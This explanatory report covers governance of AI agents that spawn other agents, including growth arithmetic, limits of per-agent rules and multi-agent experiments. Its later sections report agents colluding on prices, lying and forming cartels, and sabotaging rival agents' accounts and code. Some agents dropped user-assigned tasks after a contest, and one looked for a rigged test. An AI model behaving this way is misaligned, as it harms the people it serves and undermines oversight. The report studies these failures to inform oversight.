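# Governing populations of AI agents that create further agents

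## How do AI agents create other agents, and how many can there be?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can keep working for minutes or days instead of stopping after one response. It can plan, use tools to open files, search the web or run programs, and read the results before continuing. Many agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work, and some of those can start more. A company that approves one agent for one job may therefore end up running fifty, or several thousand, without anyone having chosen the number.

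The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It runs the loop and turns the model's outputs into actions. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven rely mainly on the same cycle, in which the model writes down a thought and requests an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before its next thought. The request is a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The model cannot access files or networks directly. It only outputs text, and the harness's code determines whether that text leads to an action.

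An instance is one running copy of an agent. Many instances can share one model, but each has its own instructions and history. A system's population is all the instances running in it, whoever started them. One practical reason to run more than one instance is that each has a limited context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and a second instance adds a second, empty window.

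### One act of spawning

Spawning is the act of one agent starting another. The agent that does the starting is the parent, and the new one is its sub-agent, or child. In a typical harness it goes like this:

1. The parent writes a task. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, describe a harness in which the parent calls a function, `launch_subagent`, with a goal in ordinary language: find the opening hours of these four museums, say, and return them as a table.
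2. The harness starts an instance. It checks the call against any limits on depth and number that its developers have set, then opens a new loop. The child can run on the parent's model or on a different one.
3. The child receives instructions, tools and credentials (the keys and logins that let software act on outside services). It usually begins without the parent's history, though not always: Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can inherit the very conversation that it should be checking independently. Claude Code also connects to outside services under the user's identity, by Soldani's account. A service that sees only that identity cannot tell whether the person, the parent or a grandchild made a request.
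4. The child runs its own loop until it finishes or hits a limit. Google's Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent a maximum number of turns and a deadline, and when the deadline passes it allows one last turn for handing over whatever the child has.
5. A result returns. It enters the parent's history the way the output of any other tool would.

A parent agent delegates to keep the child's intermediate steps from filling its own context window. As a result, the parent normally sees the child's answer but little of how the child reached it.

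An agent that can run shell commands may not need the spawning tool to create another agent. If the machine has an agent program and a working login, the agent can start another copy of the program with one command, and the first agent's harness treats this like any other command.

### Workers, trees and peers

The simplest arrangement has one orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and collects their results. The workers don't create agents, so the population is one plus the number of workers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to work this way. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the developers updated only the orchestrator and kept the workers on an older version of the model.

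In a recursive tree, child agents can create children of their own. Each node is one instance working on one task, with the original task at the root. The tree's shape forms during the run.

A swarm is a population of agents that message each other as peers and divide work among themselves. None of them needs to be in charge. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach objectives together, according to interviews with its researcher Noam Brown summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI. Brown said this was very difficult to train because earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone and coped badly with incoming messages. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 formed teams and split up the work without being prompted to.

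Creating agents and communicating with them are separate abilities. A person with a script can launch a swarm of thousands of agents, none of which created another. A recursive tree can also grow large while each agent exchanges text only with its parent and children. If agents can both create others and communicate beyond their parent and children, a record of which agent created which is no longer enough to tell which agents influenced one another.

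### Who decides to spawn

Five of the 13 coding agents in Rombaut's comparison have explicit mechanisms for creating other agents, and each mechanism works differently.

| Coding agent | How a sub-agent comes about | What the harness fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | The model calls `spawn_agent`; it can later send the child input, wait for it, resume it or close it | A maximum depth, at which the harness switches the spawning tools off |
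| OpenCode | The model calls a `task` tool and picks a specialist: build, plan, explore or general | The list of specialists and the tools each one gets |
| OpenHands | The model issues a delegation action, and the parent's controller creates a child controller | A shared event record that captures delegation along with every other action |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | A separate executor runs the sub-agent in a loop of its own | A turn limit, a deadline and the final turn |

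The fifth, Cline, gives the model two simpler delegation tools. In Codex CLI, the model chooses when to spawn an agent, what to ask it for and when to collect the answer. In OpenCode, the model chooses among roles that the developers wrote in advance, but these roles restrict agents less than they appear to. For example, the planning specialist cannot use the file-editing tools on most paths, but it can still use the shell, and shell commands can write files.

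Some sub-agents start without the main model asking for them. Codex CLI has a safety sub-agent that scores the risk of tool calls, and its background memory process uses another to merge notes from past sessions. Codex CLI's main model can also create sub-agents as it chooses, so reading the code gives only an upper limit on how many there can be. Prometheus, a research system, nests its work at least four levels deep but follows a graph that its developers drew beforehand, so someone reading its code could work out most of what it will run.

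Rombaut's evidence reliably shows what one fixed version of each of these programs permitted. It cannot show how often agents create other agents in daily use, and it omits Claude Code, which Anthropic distributes without readable source. Gandhi and colleagues classify both Claude Code and Codex as having no experiments beyond one level of delegation, although the depth setting in Codex CLI's code allows for more levels.

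### Training a model to delegate

In most of these products, developers built the spawning feature around a finished model. Gandhi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, instead trained the model to spawn agents. Their method, Recursive Agent Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The same model serves as every agent in the tree, so it has to learn how to do a task, how to delegate one, and when delegating is worthwhile.

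Every agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average of s over its immediate children)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's success at its own task. It comes from an exact check where the task allows one, and otherwise from a second language model acting as judge. λ sets the weight of a bonus for good delegation, which an agent without children doesn't get. With λ = 0.4, a parent that solves its task while two of its four children solve theirs earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2.

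The researchers train the model by running several trees on the same root task and comparing each agent's reward with the average root reward of the other trees. They give every depth equal total weight because the lower levels can hold many more agents than the root and would otherwise dominate training. The separate rewards for sub-agents and the weighting by depth both mattered. In one comparison, the model solved 89% of the test tasks with both and 61% with neither.

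The averaging in the formula is important. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for the number of successful children. Under that rule, a parent with ten trivial, successful children earns 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5, while the averaged bonus would give it 1.4. The model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy and unnecessary tasks. The number of sub-agents and the time per training step grew out of control, and after about 40 steps the success rate also fell. A small mistake in what the researchers counted caused the growth in sub-agents, without any instruction to create more of them.

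With the averaged bonus or none, the trained model delegated usefully. The main test was a synthetic crafting game in which making an item requires first making others, through several layers. The researchers trained only on tasks of medium difficulty. On hard tasks, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time, while a single agent trained on the same tasks succeeded 20% of the time, even though it had enough context for the whole task. On the hard tasks that both could solve, the recursive agent took 694 steps and the single agent took 252, but the recursive agent finished in 73 seconds instead of 180 because many of its child agents ran in parallel.

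The results were different for web research, where success on 50 held-out questions rose from 24% to 40%, but the time taken on questions that both systems solved rose from about 13 seconds to 233 seconds. Each sub-question depended on the answer to the previous one, and only 1.6% of delegations ran concurrently, compared with 84% in the crafting game.

Training allowed at most six levels of delegation, but when the researchers raised the cap to 12 for testing, the model used up to ten on hard problems. It had learned to divide work in general, and it kept doing so beyond the depth used in training. On long-document tasks, nearly all successful runs stopped at one level because splitting the text once was enough.

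These were small models (4 and 30 billion parameters), each trained on a single kind of task, and the sub-tasks were mostly smaller versions of the parent's task. Gandhi and colleagues say that mixed work, where one child retrieves information and another debugs, remains to be studied.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose every agent creates b children, and this continues for d levels below the root. The levels hold 1, b, b² and so on up to b^d agents, and the total is

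N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

for any b above 1. With b = 5 and d = 3 that makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. With b = 10 and the same depth it makes 1,111, and at d = 6 it makes 1,111,111. A limit on depth alone therefore promises little. Under the cap of 12 in the crafting-game tests, agents with two children each could fill a tree of 8,191, and agents with three children each a tree of 797,161. (The actual trees stayed well short of full.)

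Most agents in a full tree are on the last level. The first example has 125 of its 156 agents there, and the second has 1,000 of its 1,111. The typical agent in a large tree is therefore as far from the human who started the tree as the limits allow.

Real agents do not all create the same number of children. Say that each creates m others on average, and that each agent's choice is independent of the rest. Mathematicians call this a branching process; they first used it in the nineteenth century to study how family names die out. Level k then holds m^k agents in expectation. If m is below 1, the expected total over all levels is

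1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

The expected population is 2 when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9, and 100 when m = 0.99. It has no bound when m is 1 or more. A prompt change that raises m from 0.9 to 0.99 would be hard to notice in any one agent, but it multiplies the expected population by ten. Training with Gandhi and colleagues' faulty bonus can be read as a process that kept raising m.

Single runs can also differ widely from the average. If m is 0.9 and the number of children follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the total number of agents averages 10 with a standard deviation of 30. Above the threshold, chance matters even more. Suppose an agent starts two children with probability 0.6 and none with probability 0.4, so that m = 1.2. The probability q that its tree dies out by itself satisfies q = 0.4 + 0.6q², and the applicable solution is q = 2/3.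 On average, two runs in three die out, and the other grows until something external stops it. A developer who makes three test runs therefore has roughly a 30% chance of seeing all three die out and noticing no problem.

The independence assumption is the weak part. Sub-tasks usually get smaller as a tree deepens, which lowers m from level to level. But agents that share a model and instructions will tend to react alike, so if a broken service leads each of them to retry through a new child, m can jump everywhere at once. With a firm depth limit, the expected total stays finite for any value of m. When m is not 1, replacing b with m in the first formula gives this total.

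### Populations in 2026

The largest population of agents on record for a single task is the group that produced OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group had on the order of 10,000 agents running concurrently. They produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). A group of nearly 100 agents had earlier spent about 50 hours on a related problem.

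People did much of the organising. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising, and used Codex to gather the most useful findings and pass them between groups. OpenAI describes large peer groups under human direction and does not say whether any agent started another, so its account is not evidence that the 10,000 agents came from agents creating other agents.

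It is not clear that the task needed so many agents. According to Understanding AI, Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well and that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord has estimated how much such swarms gain from extra members, using an exponent, λ (unrelated to the bonus weight above), that economists apply to human teams. Speed grows as the number of workers to the power λ, which he puts between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten times the agents would then finish the work three to five times as fast and, because they run for a shorter time, cost only about two to three times as much. The extra cost discourages larger populations, but only weakly when a company wants results quickly.

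Anthropic's number is larger and comes from everyday work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which draws on a post Anthropic published in September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000.

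Both companies count the agents running at one moment, but the growth formulas give the total that ever existed in a tree, which can be much larger. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number running equals the rate of starts multiplied by the average lifetime. For Anthropic, 30,000 agents running at a time would mean 720,000 new ones a day if each lasted an hour, or 30,000 if each lasted a day. Neither news report gives a lifetime.

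They do not break the figure down by who started the agents, either. The cases in which one agent certainly started another are smaller in scale: the trees in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, and the ordinary delegation built into coding tools. Soldani writes that Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in a single run, but that is a limit, not a measure of actual use. On a platform with such a limit, 30,000 agents could in principle come from about thirty human requests or from 30,000 separate ones, and the published figure is consistent with both.

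## Which rules for single agents stop working when agents can create agents?

Anyone setting rules for a platform's 30,000 agents faces a very different problem if the agents come from thirty requests than if they come from 30,000. Most existing rules are per-agent rules, which apply to a single agent. They might cap its spending at 1,000 dollars or require somebody to approve it before it goes live. A population-level rule covers the total or combined behaviour of many agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives mostly per-agent advice. It recommends that organisations give agents identities, limit their tools and access, test them before deployment and log their actions.

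We can test whether a single-agent rule still works under spawning by assuming that every agent obeys it and asking whether the population then behaves as the rule's author wanted.

### Registration and identity

A register of agents is useful if it lists the agents that are running and each entry still refers to the same thing next week. Spawning makes both conditions harder to meet. A sub-agent may start and finish within a minute, and an agent with shell access can start a copy that the harness never counts. IMDA calls growth in agents that nobody manages centrally "agent sprawl".

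*New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, from Human Resources Online, reports that under the Singapore framework each agent should have a unique identity linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If a link to another agent is enough, an investigator can trace a sub-agent three levels down to a person only if the records of its parent and grandparent both survive. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, from the law firm CMS, describes the supervisor as a human user or department. That stricter version works better for a tree of agents because it links each agent directly to a user or department.

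*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented case to show how hard it can be even to count agents. In 2030, someone lets a Claude agent speed up a slow home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. One question is whether the original Claude and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

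How to count agents depends on what the count is for. To hold a person responsible, an investigator has to tie each action to the human behind it, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Licensing also needs thin identity, because a licence to run medical agents means little if nobody can connect an agent to the licence holder. Thick identity means sorting the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty such as the loss of funds reaches the ones that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both. Most rules inside a company need only thin identity, so they still work for eighteen agents with one owner as long as each agent can be traced to that owner.

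### Permissions

A permission check compares an agent's request with a list of what that agent may do. The list protects an organisation only if it fits both the agent's work and the people the agent works for.

Agents in companies usually run under the account of whoever created them. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a healthcare governance professional worries that someone with access to patient records could create an agent and let a colleague without that access use it to get at the records. This is not a recorded breach, but it fits a known security problem called the confused deputy, in which a party without a permission gets an agent that has it to act on its behalf. When agents can create agents, the same thing can happen at every level of a tree of agents without any person deciding to share anything.

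Permissions can also spread from one agent to others. Soldani writes that when a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user approves more than the single call, the approval covers the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who thinks they are authorizing one sub-agent therefore authorizes the others too.

Fixed roles have limited use because a parent agent may decide what a child agent should do only during the run. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends that software check each requested permission against the current task and give a sub-agent only the tools and data it needs. The usual safeguard is attenuation, which means that a child never gets more authority than its parent.

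Even if every agent's permissions are set perfectly, agents can still leak data together. Suppose one sub-agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can email outsiders but cannot open the records. The first summarises the records and passes the summary to the second, which emails it to an outsider. Customer data has now left the company, although both agents kept to their permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes from such cases that governance has to work at the level of the organisation, because detecting the breach requires seeing what both agents did.

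### Approval before deployment

Approval works well in one of IMDA's case studies. Before the automation company Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

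Dayos could do this because it had a complete list of request types. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that general-purpose agents have no such list. Their report, written by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government and published in August 2026, examines how groups of agents fail and what organisations can do about it. Conventional risk assessment requires the assessor to know every activity in advance. When nobody can list a system's activities, assessors often refuse to approve it, or developers restrict it until someone can. If the system can also create agents, the assessor doesn't know what those agents will be either. For example, a form that describes one agent and its five tools doesn't cover a sub-agent whose instructions the parent will write next month.

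Reid and colleagues raise two possible replacements. Organisations could approve the agents' plans instead of the agents, or treat an agent like an apprentice and gather evidence of its reliability over time. Approving plans seems to suit spawning better, because a plan can include the sub-agents it would create. A sub-agent that exists for one minute has no time to build a record. The report also notes that nobody can sanction an AI or make it answer for its actions.

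The Dayos scheme could still work when agents create agents, because it assigns tiers to types of request. If software sorts every sub-agent's actions in the same way, it doesn't matter which agent is acting.

### Safety testing

Suppose tests show that an agent breaks a certain rule in 0.1% of its tasks, which a company might accept. If a run involves N agents with one task each, and each breaks the rule with probability p independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is

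1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, this is about 14% for the tree of 156 agents and 67% for the tree of 1,111.

Reducing the larger tree's risk to 1% would require each agent's breach rate to be about nine in a million. A statistical rule of thumb is that n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below nine in a million takes about 330,000.

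Those trials would still cover only what one agent can do wrong alone. IMDA warns that agents working together can behave in ways that nobody could predict from testing each individually. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system in a controlled environment, beginning with few agents and few possible actions. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing sub-agent or a corrupted result, and see whether the system contains them. This takes many runs, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and every test needs repeating since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. When agents can create agents, testers also have to decide how large a population to test, and the result gives little assurance about a larger one.

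### What shared models change

The figures of 14% and 67% depend on the agents failing independently, but failures within one tree are usually correlated. The agents often run on the same model with similar instructions, so they share flaws, and a misleading document can affect every agent that reads it. Different models share mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

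Suppose nothing triggers the flaw in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, every agent reads something that triggers it, and each then has a 10% chance of breaking the rule. The average breach rate per agent is still 0.1%, but the results for a population are very different.

| | Chance of any breach | Average number of breaches when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 156 agents, independent | 14% | 1.1 |
| 156 agents, shared trigger | 1% | 16 |
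| 1,111 agents, independent | 67% | 1.7 |
| 1,111 agents, shared trigger | 1% | 111 |

A calculation that assumes agents fail independently overstates how often something goes wrong and understates how much goes wrong at once. Even 3,000 clean trials prove little if none of them included the conditions that trigger the error. By the time a person has read the first alert, a hundred other agents may have made the same mistake. A second agent that checks the work may miss the error if it has the same blind spot.

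Sharing does have one advantage. When developers correct a fault in shared instructions, they correct it for every instance that starts afterwards.

### Spending and rate limits

If each agent may spend 1,000 dollars, a tree of 156 agents may spend 156,000 dollars, and a tree of 1,111 may spend 1,111,000, without any agent exceeding its limit. Rate limits have the same weakness. If each agent may send a website 60 requests a minute, 156 agents may send 9,360.

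*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), a philosophy paper on moral status, discusses the same difficulty using an imagined being that can divide and merge at will. If each copy gets a full share of resources and a vote, the being can divide just to collect more of both. If all the copies have to split one share and one vote, those that want to stay separate end up poor and underrepresented.

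The concern about fairness doesn't apply to budgets, but the practical problem does. Splitting 1,000 dollars equally among 156 agents gives each about 6.41 dollars, which could stop a useful agent halfway while others leave their money unspent. It works better to have all the agents share one account, with software that refuses any purchase exceeding the remaining balance. This is already a population-level rule, and it requires every purchase to go through the same counter.

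Operating systems have long had this problem. A memory limit on each running program does little against a program that keeps starting others, so Linux can also limit the number of processes per user and the total memory used by a group of processes.

Some agent products also have limits of this kind. Soldani writes that, by default, Claude Code allows twenty sub-agents at a time in a session and nests them at most three layers deep. However, a resumed sub-agent can start when all twenty places are taken, and a mode called ultracode doesn't enforce the limit of twenty. Even without these exceptions, the limit doesn't cap the total number of sub-agents a session can run. If each lasts a minute, a session can run 1,200 in an hour, and if each can spend 1,000 dollars, together they could spend 1.2 million dollars.

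### Activity logs and attribution

A single agent's log is useful to an investigator because it records everything the agent did, in order. When agents create other agents, this information is spread over many logs, and an outside service's records may not show which agent took which action if several agents share an account.

Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which investigators can fail to establish which agent caused an outcome:

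- The record is incomplete or scattered, so nobody can reconstruct the chain of events.
- The record is complete, but it is hard to identify the decisive step in it.
- There is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Better records help with the first two, but not the third. If a small public archive can handle 100 requests a minute, it will fail when 156 agents each send it one request in the same minute. Removing any one agent would not prevent the failure, because 155 requests would still arrive. Even from a perfect log, investigators would learn only that no single agent made the difference. Reid and colleagues conclude that in such cases investigators can attribute the harm only to the whole set of agents that took part. They advise organisations to settle in advance which system owner or role will answer for the outcome.

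An investigator may also find the agent but not the person behind it. This happens when agents use a shared account, when an agent serves several people and nobody records whose task it was doing, or when the organisation never linked the agent's identity to an owner. Reid and colleagues think existing technical standards can fix all of these problems.

### Do failures decompose?

Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices that come under stress: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a person or organisation. When agents create agents, somebody has to limit each new mandate and end it in time, or an orphaned agent may keep running after its parent has stopped. Oversight means that responsible people can see what agents do, understand it and intervene. More agents produce more for reviewers to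 read, and the reasoning behind one decision may be spread across several agents. Evaluation establishes whether a system is fit for its purpose, before and after deployment.

All four reflect a broader claim, that failures do not decompose across individual agents. An engineer can usually take a failed machine apart and look for the broken component, but when agents interact, the system can fail even though every component is working as its designers intended. The leaked customer summary and the overloaded archive are both failures of this sort. Reid and colleagues infer that governance has to target the system the agents form rather than individual agents.

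That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They say that many of the failures in their report are single-agent failures that spread or grow, and they cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure. Better planners would have prevented many of those failures. The report is also a framework built from published research and consultations with industry, and it doesn't estimate how often populations fail without a faulty agent. Its survey of industry found that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately, with coding tools as the main exception. The examples do establish that a population can fail even when every agent in it passes its own checks, so other checks are needed too.

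### The case for keeping per-agent rules

A company writes rules for a role and applies them to whoever fills it. It can do the same with agents by attaching rules to the template from which the harness starts them. If a research template allows access to three databases and no email, the ten-thousandth instance has the same limits as the first, and nobody needs to know in advance how many there will be. The company approves and registers a short list of templates with named owners, and software registers the instances.

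Each agent instance needs its own identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that connect an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) explains that a user account isn't precise enough, because it separates only the activities of different users, and that an attacker can easily imitate an AI system's name. In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), even an agent that exists for only a few seconds gets a unique identifier, and a copy of an agent gets a new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which make it possible to monitor one running program or restrict its resources without affecting the others.

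This reply is largely convincing inside one organisation. The organisation controls the accounts, can refuse service to any agent without an identifier, and can require each child's record to include its parent and owner. That would deal with most registration problems and many problems with permissions and logs. It would also catch the agent that another agent started through the shell, at least when the new agent tried to use a company system.

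These measures have limits, though. Attackers can steal identifiers, and there may be nobody with the authority to issue them across organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, judged it too early to know whether such schemes will be effective or practical at scale. Even a faultless template sets only what each instance may do, not what all the instances may do together. A thousand instances with budgets of 1,000 dollars each can still spend a million dollars.

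### Sorting the rules

Rules about totals, probabilities or combinations can fail when agents create agents, even if each agent complies, so they have to be restated for the population. Rules about an agent's identity or authority still work if every new agent inherits them. Rules that apply to a single action, whoever performs it, still work unchanged as long as software checks the action itself.

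| What happens to the rule | Examples | Form it takes when agents can create agents |
|---|---|---|
| Survives unchanged | A ban on deleting the production database; human approval for each irreversible action | The same check for every agent, at the point where the action would happen |
| Survives if inherited | Registration and identity; access to tools and data; the duty to keep logs | Every child gets its own identifier, its owner's name, a link to its parent, and no more authority than its parent |
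| Must be restated | Spending and rate limits | One total for the whole tree, which every agent draws on |
| Must be restated | Safety testing | Tests of the assembled system, up to a stated number of agents |
| Must be restated | Approval before deployment | Approval of the templates, the largest permitted population, and what it may do in total |
| Must be restated | Bans on combined outcomes, such as customer data leaving the company | A rule about where the data may go, however many agents handle it |

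Human approval stays in the first row of the table only while there are enough people to review the requests. The queue of requests grows with the tree of agents, even though the rule for each action stays the same. Permissions also belong in more than one row. Inheritance can keep each sub-agent within its parent's authority, but it cannot stop two sub-agents from combining their permissions.

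## What do experiments show as the number of agents grows?

Reid and colleagues recommend testing agents as an assembled group. Experimenters have asked whether a group does better work than one agent, whether one agent's mistake spreads to the others, and whether a person in charge can still change what the group is doing. They often mix these questions, although a group can produce excellent work and still ignore its supervisor. Most of the published numbers concern the quality of the work, and very few concern the supervisor's ability to change what the group is doing.

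### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers varied the number of agents, the model and the instructions.

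Agents added code by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that become part of the product when someone merges them. The share of merged requests fell as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, merged a large share while its agents also worked on each other's code.

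All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and players could barely understand the interface. A supervisor who tracked only the share of merged work would have seen steady progress from the newer swarms and missed these problems.

The researchers also tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Anthropic says the choice made little difference, but its charts average over all three, so readers can't check this. The result matters for control because an obvious way to manage 80 agents is to give orders to one and let it direct the others. However, the chief executive's authority came from a prompt. Anthropic doesn't describe any software that let the chief executive block a merge or stop another agent, so the experiment shows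 little about hierarchies that software enforces.

Size was less of a problem when the agents' tasks hardly depended on each other. In another experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, partly because the swarm chose where to look.

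### Agents that make the same choice

The previous section's calculations assumed that agents running on the same model can fail together. Anthropic observed this kind of conformity. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. In several runs, agents who were free to write stories on any subject gave their first story the same title. When a swarm had to build "something impressive", over half its members chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

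The tendency that causes the minor problem of identical branch names can also disable a system. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000. Requesting a place often is sensible for one agent, but it fails when every agent does it.

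Conformity also helps supervisors. If agents in the same situation behave alike, a supervisor can learn a lot about the next thousand by watching the first ten. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models, but still less than people would.

Similar agents can also cooperate against the interests of the people they deal with. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

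Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the standard theory of this game, competing sellers also end up charging identical prices, equal to their cost. Whether the agents were colluding depends on how far their prices stayed above the wholesale price, and Anthropic doesn't give those figures. If Anthropic is right, closing a message channel or reading every message won't reliably prevent coordination, because agents can coordinate through anything they can all see.

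Training can affect whether agents lie and collude. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses Claude agents that lied and formed cartels in a simulated market called Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training that made the model resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

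### Agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. Three instances of the same model had to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

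Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all of them agreed; and no settlement.

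Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end. Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models usually settled within two hours. But more capable models were not simply more peaceful. In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed on a truce.

In many successful runs, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, as a supervisor would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents ended the conflict by settling a question that belonged to their users. They held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losing agents then dropped the tasks their users had given them. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would appear neutral but probably favour Rust.

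Much of the damage also depended on permissions. An agent can disable another's account only if it has administrator rights on the machine. Without those rights, the agents could not have locked each other out, but the three instructions would still have been incompatible.

### When more agents make the work worse

Anthropic's experiments change several things at once, while *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) holds more of them fixed. Its latest version compares a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. In one kind, agents work independently and the software joins their answers together. In the other three, a central coordinator directs the agents, the agents debate as peers, or they do both. The study tests 260 combinations of agent setup, task set and model, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All had the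 same tools and the same total computing budget, so each agent in a group had less computing to use than the single agent.

Using a group instead of a single agent lowered the success rate by only 0.3% on average, but the effect varied greatly by task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Success of one agent | Independent group | Group with a coordinator |
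|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | about 0 |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. Groups split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was real work, and they used their budget on messages. All four kinds of group did worse than one agent. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents, described in the first section, did well in a crafting game, but they had been trained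 when to delegate, and items with several separate ingredients let them work in parallel.

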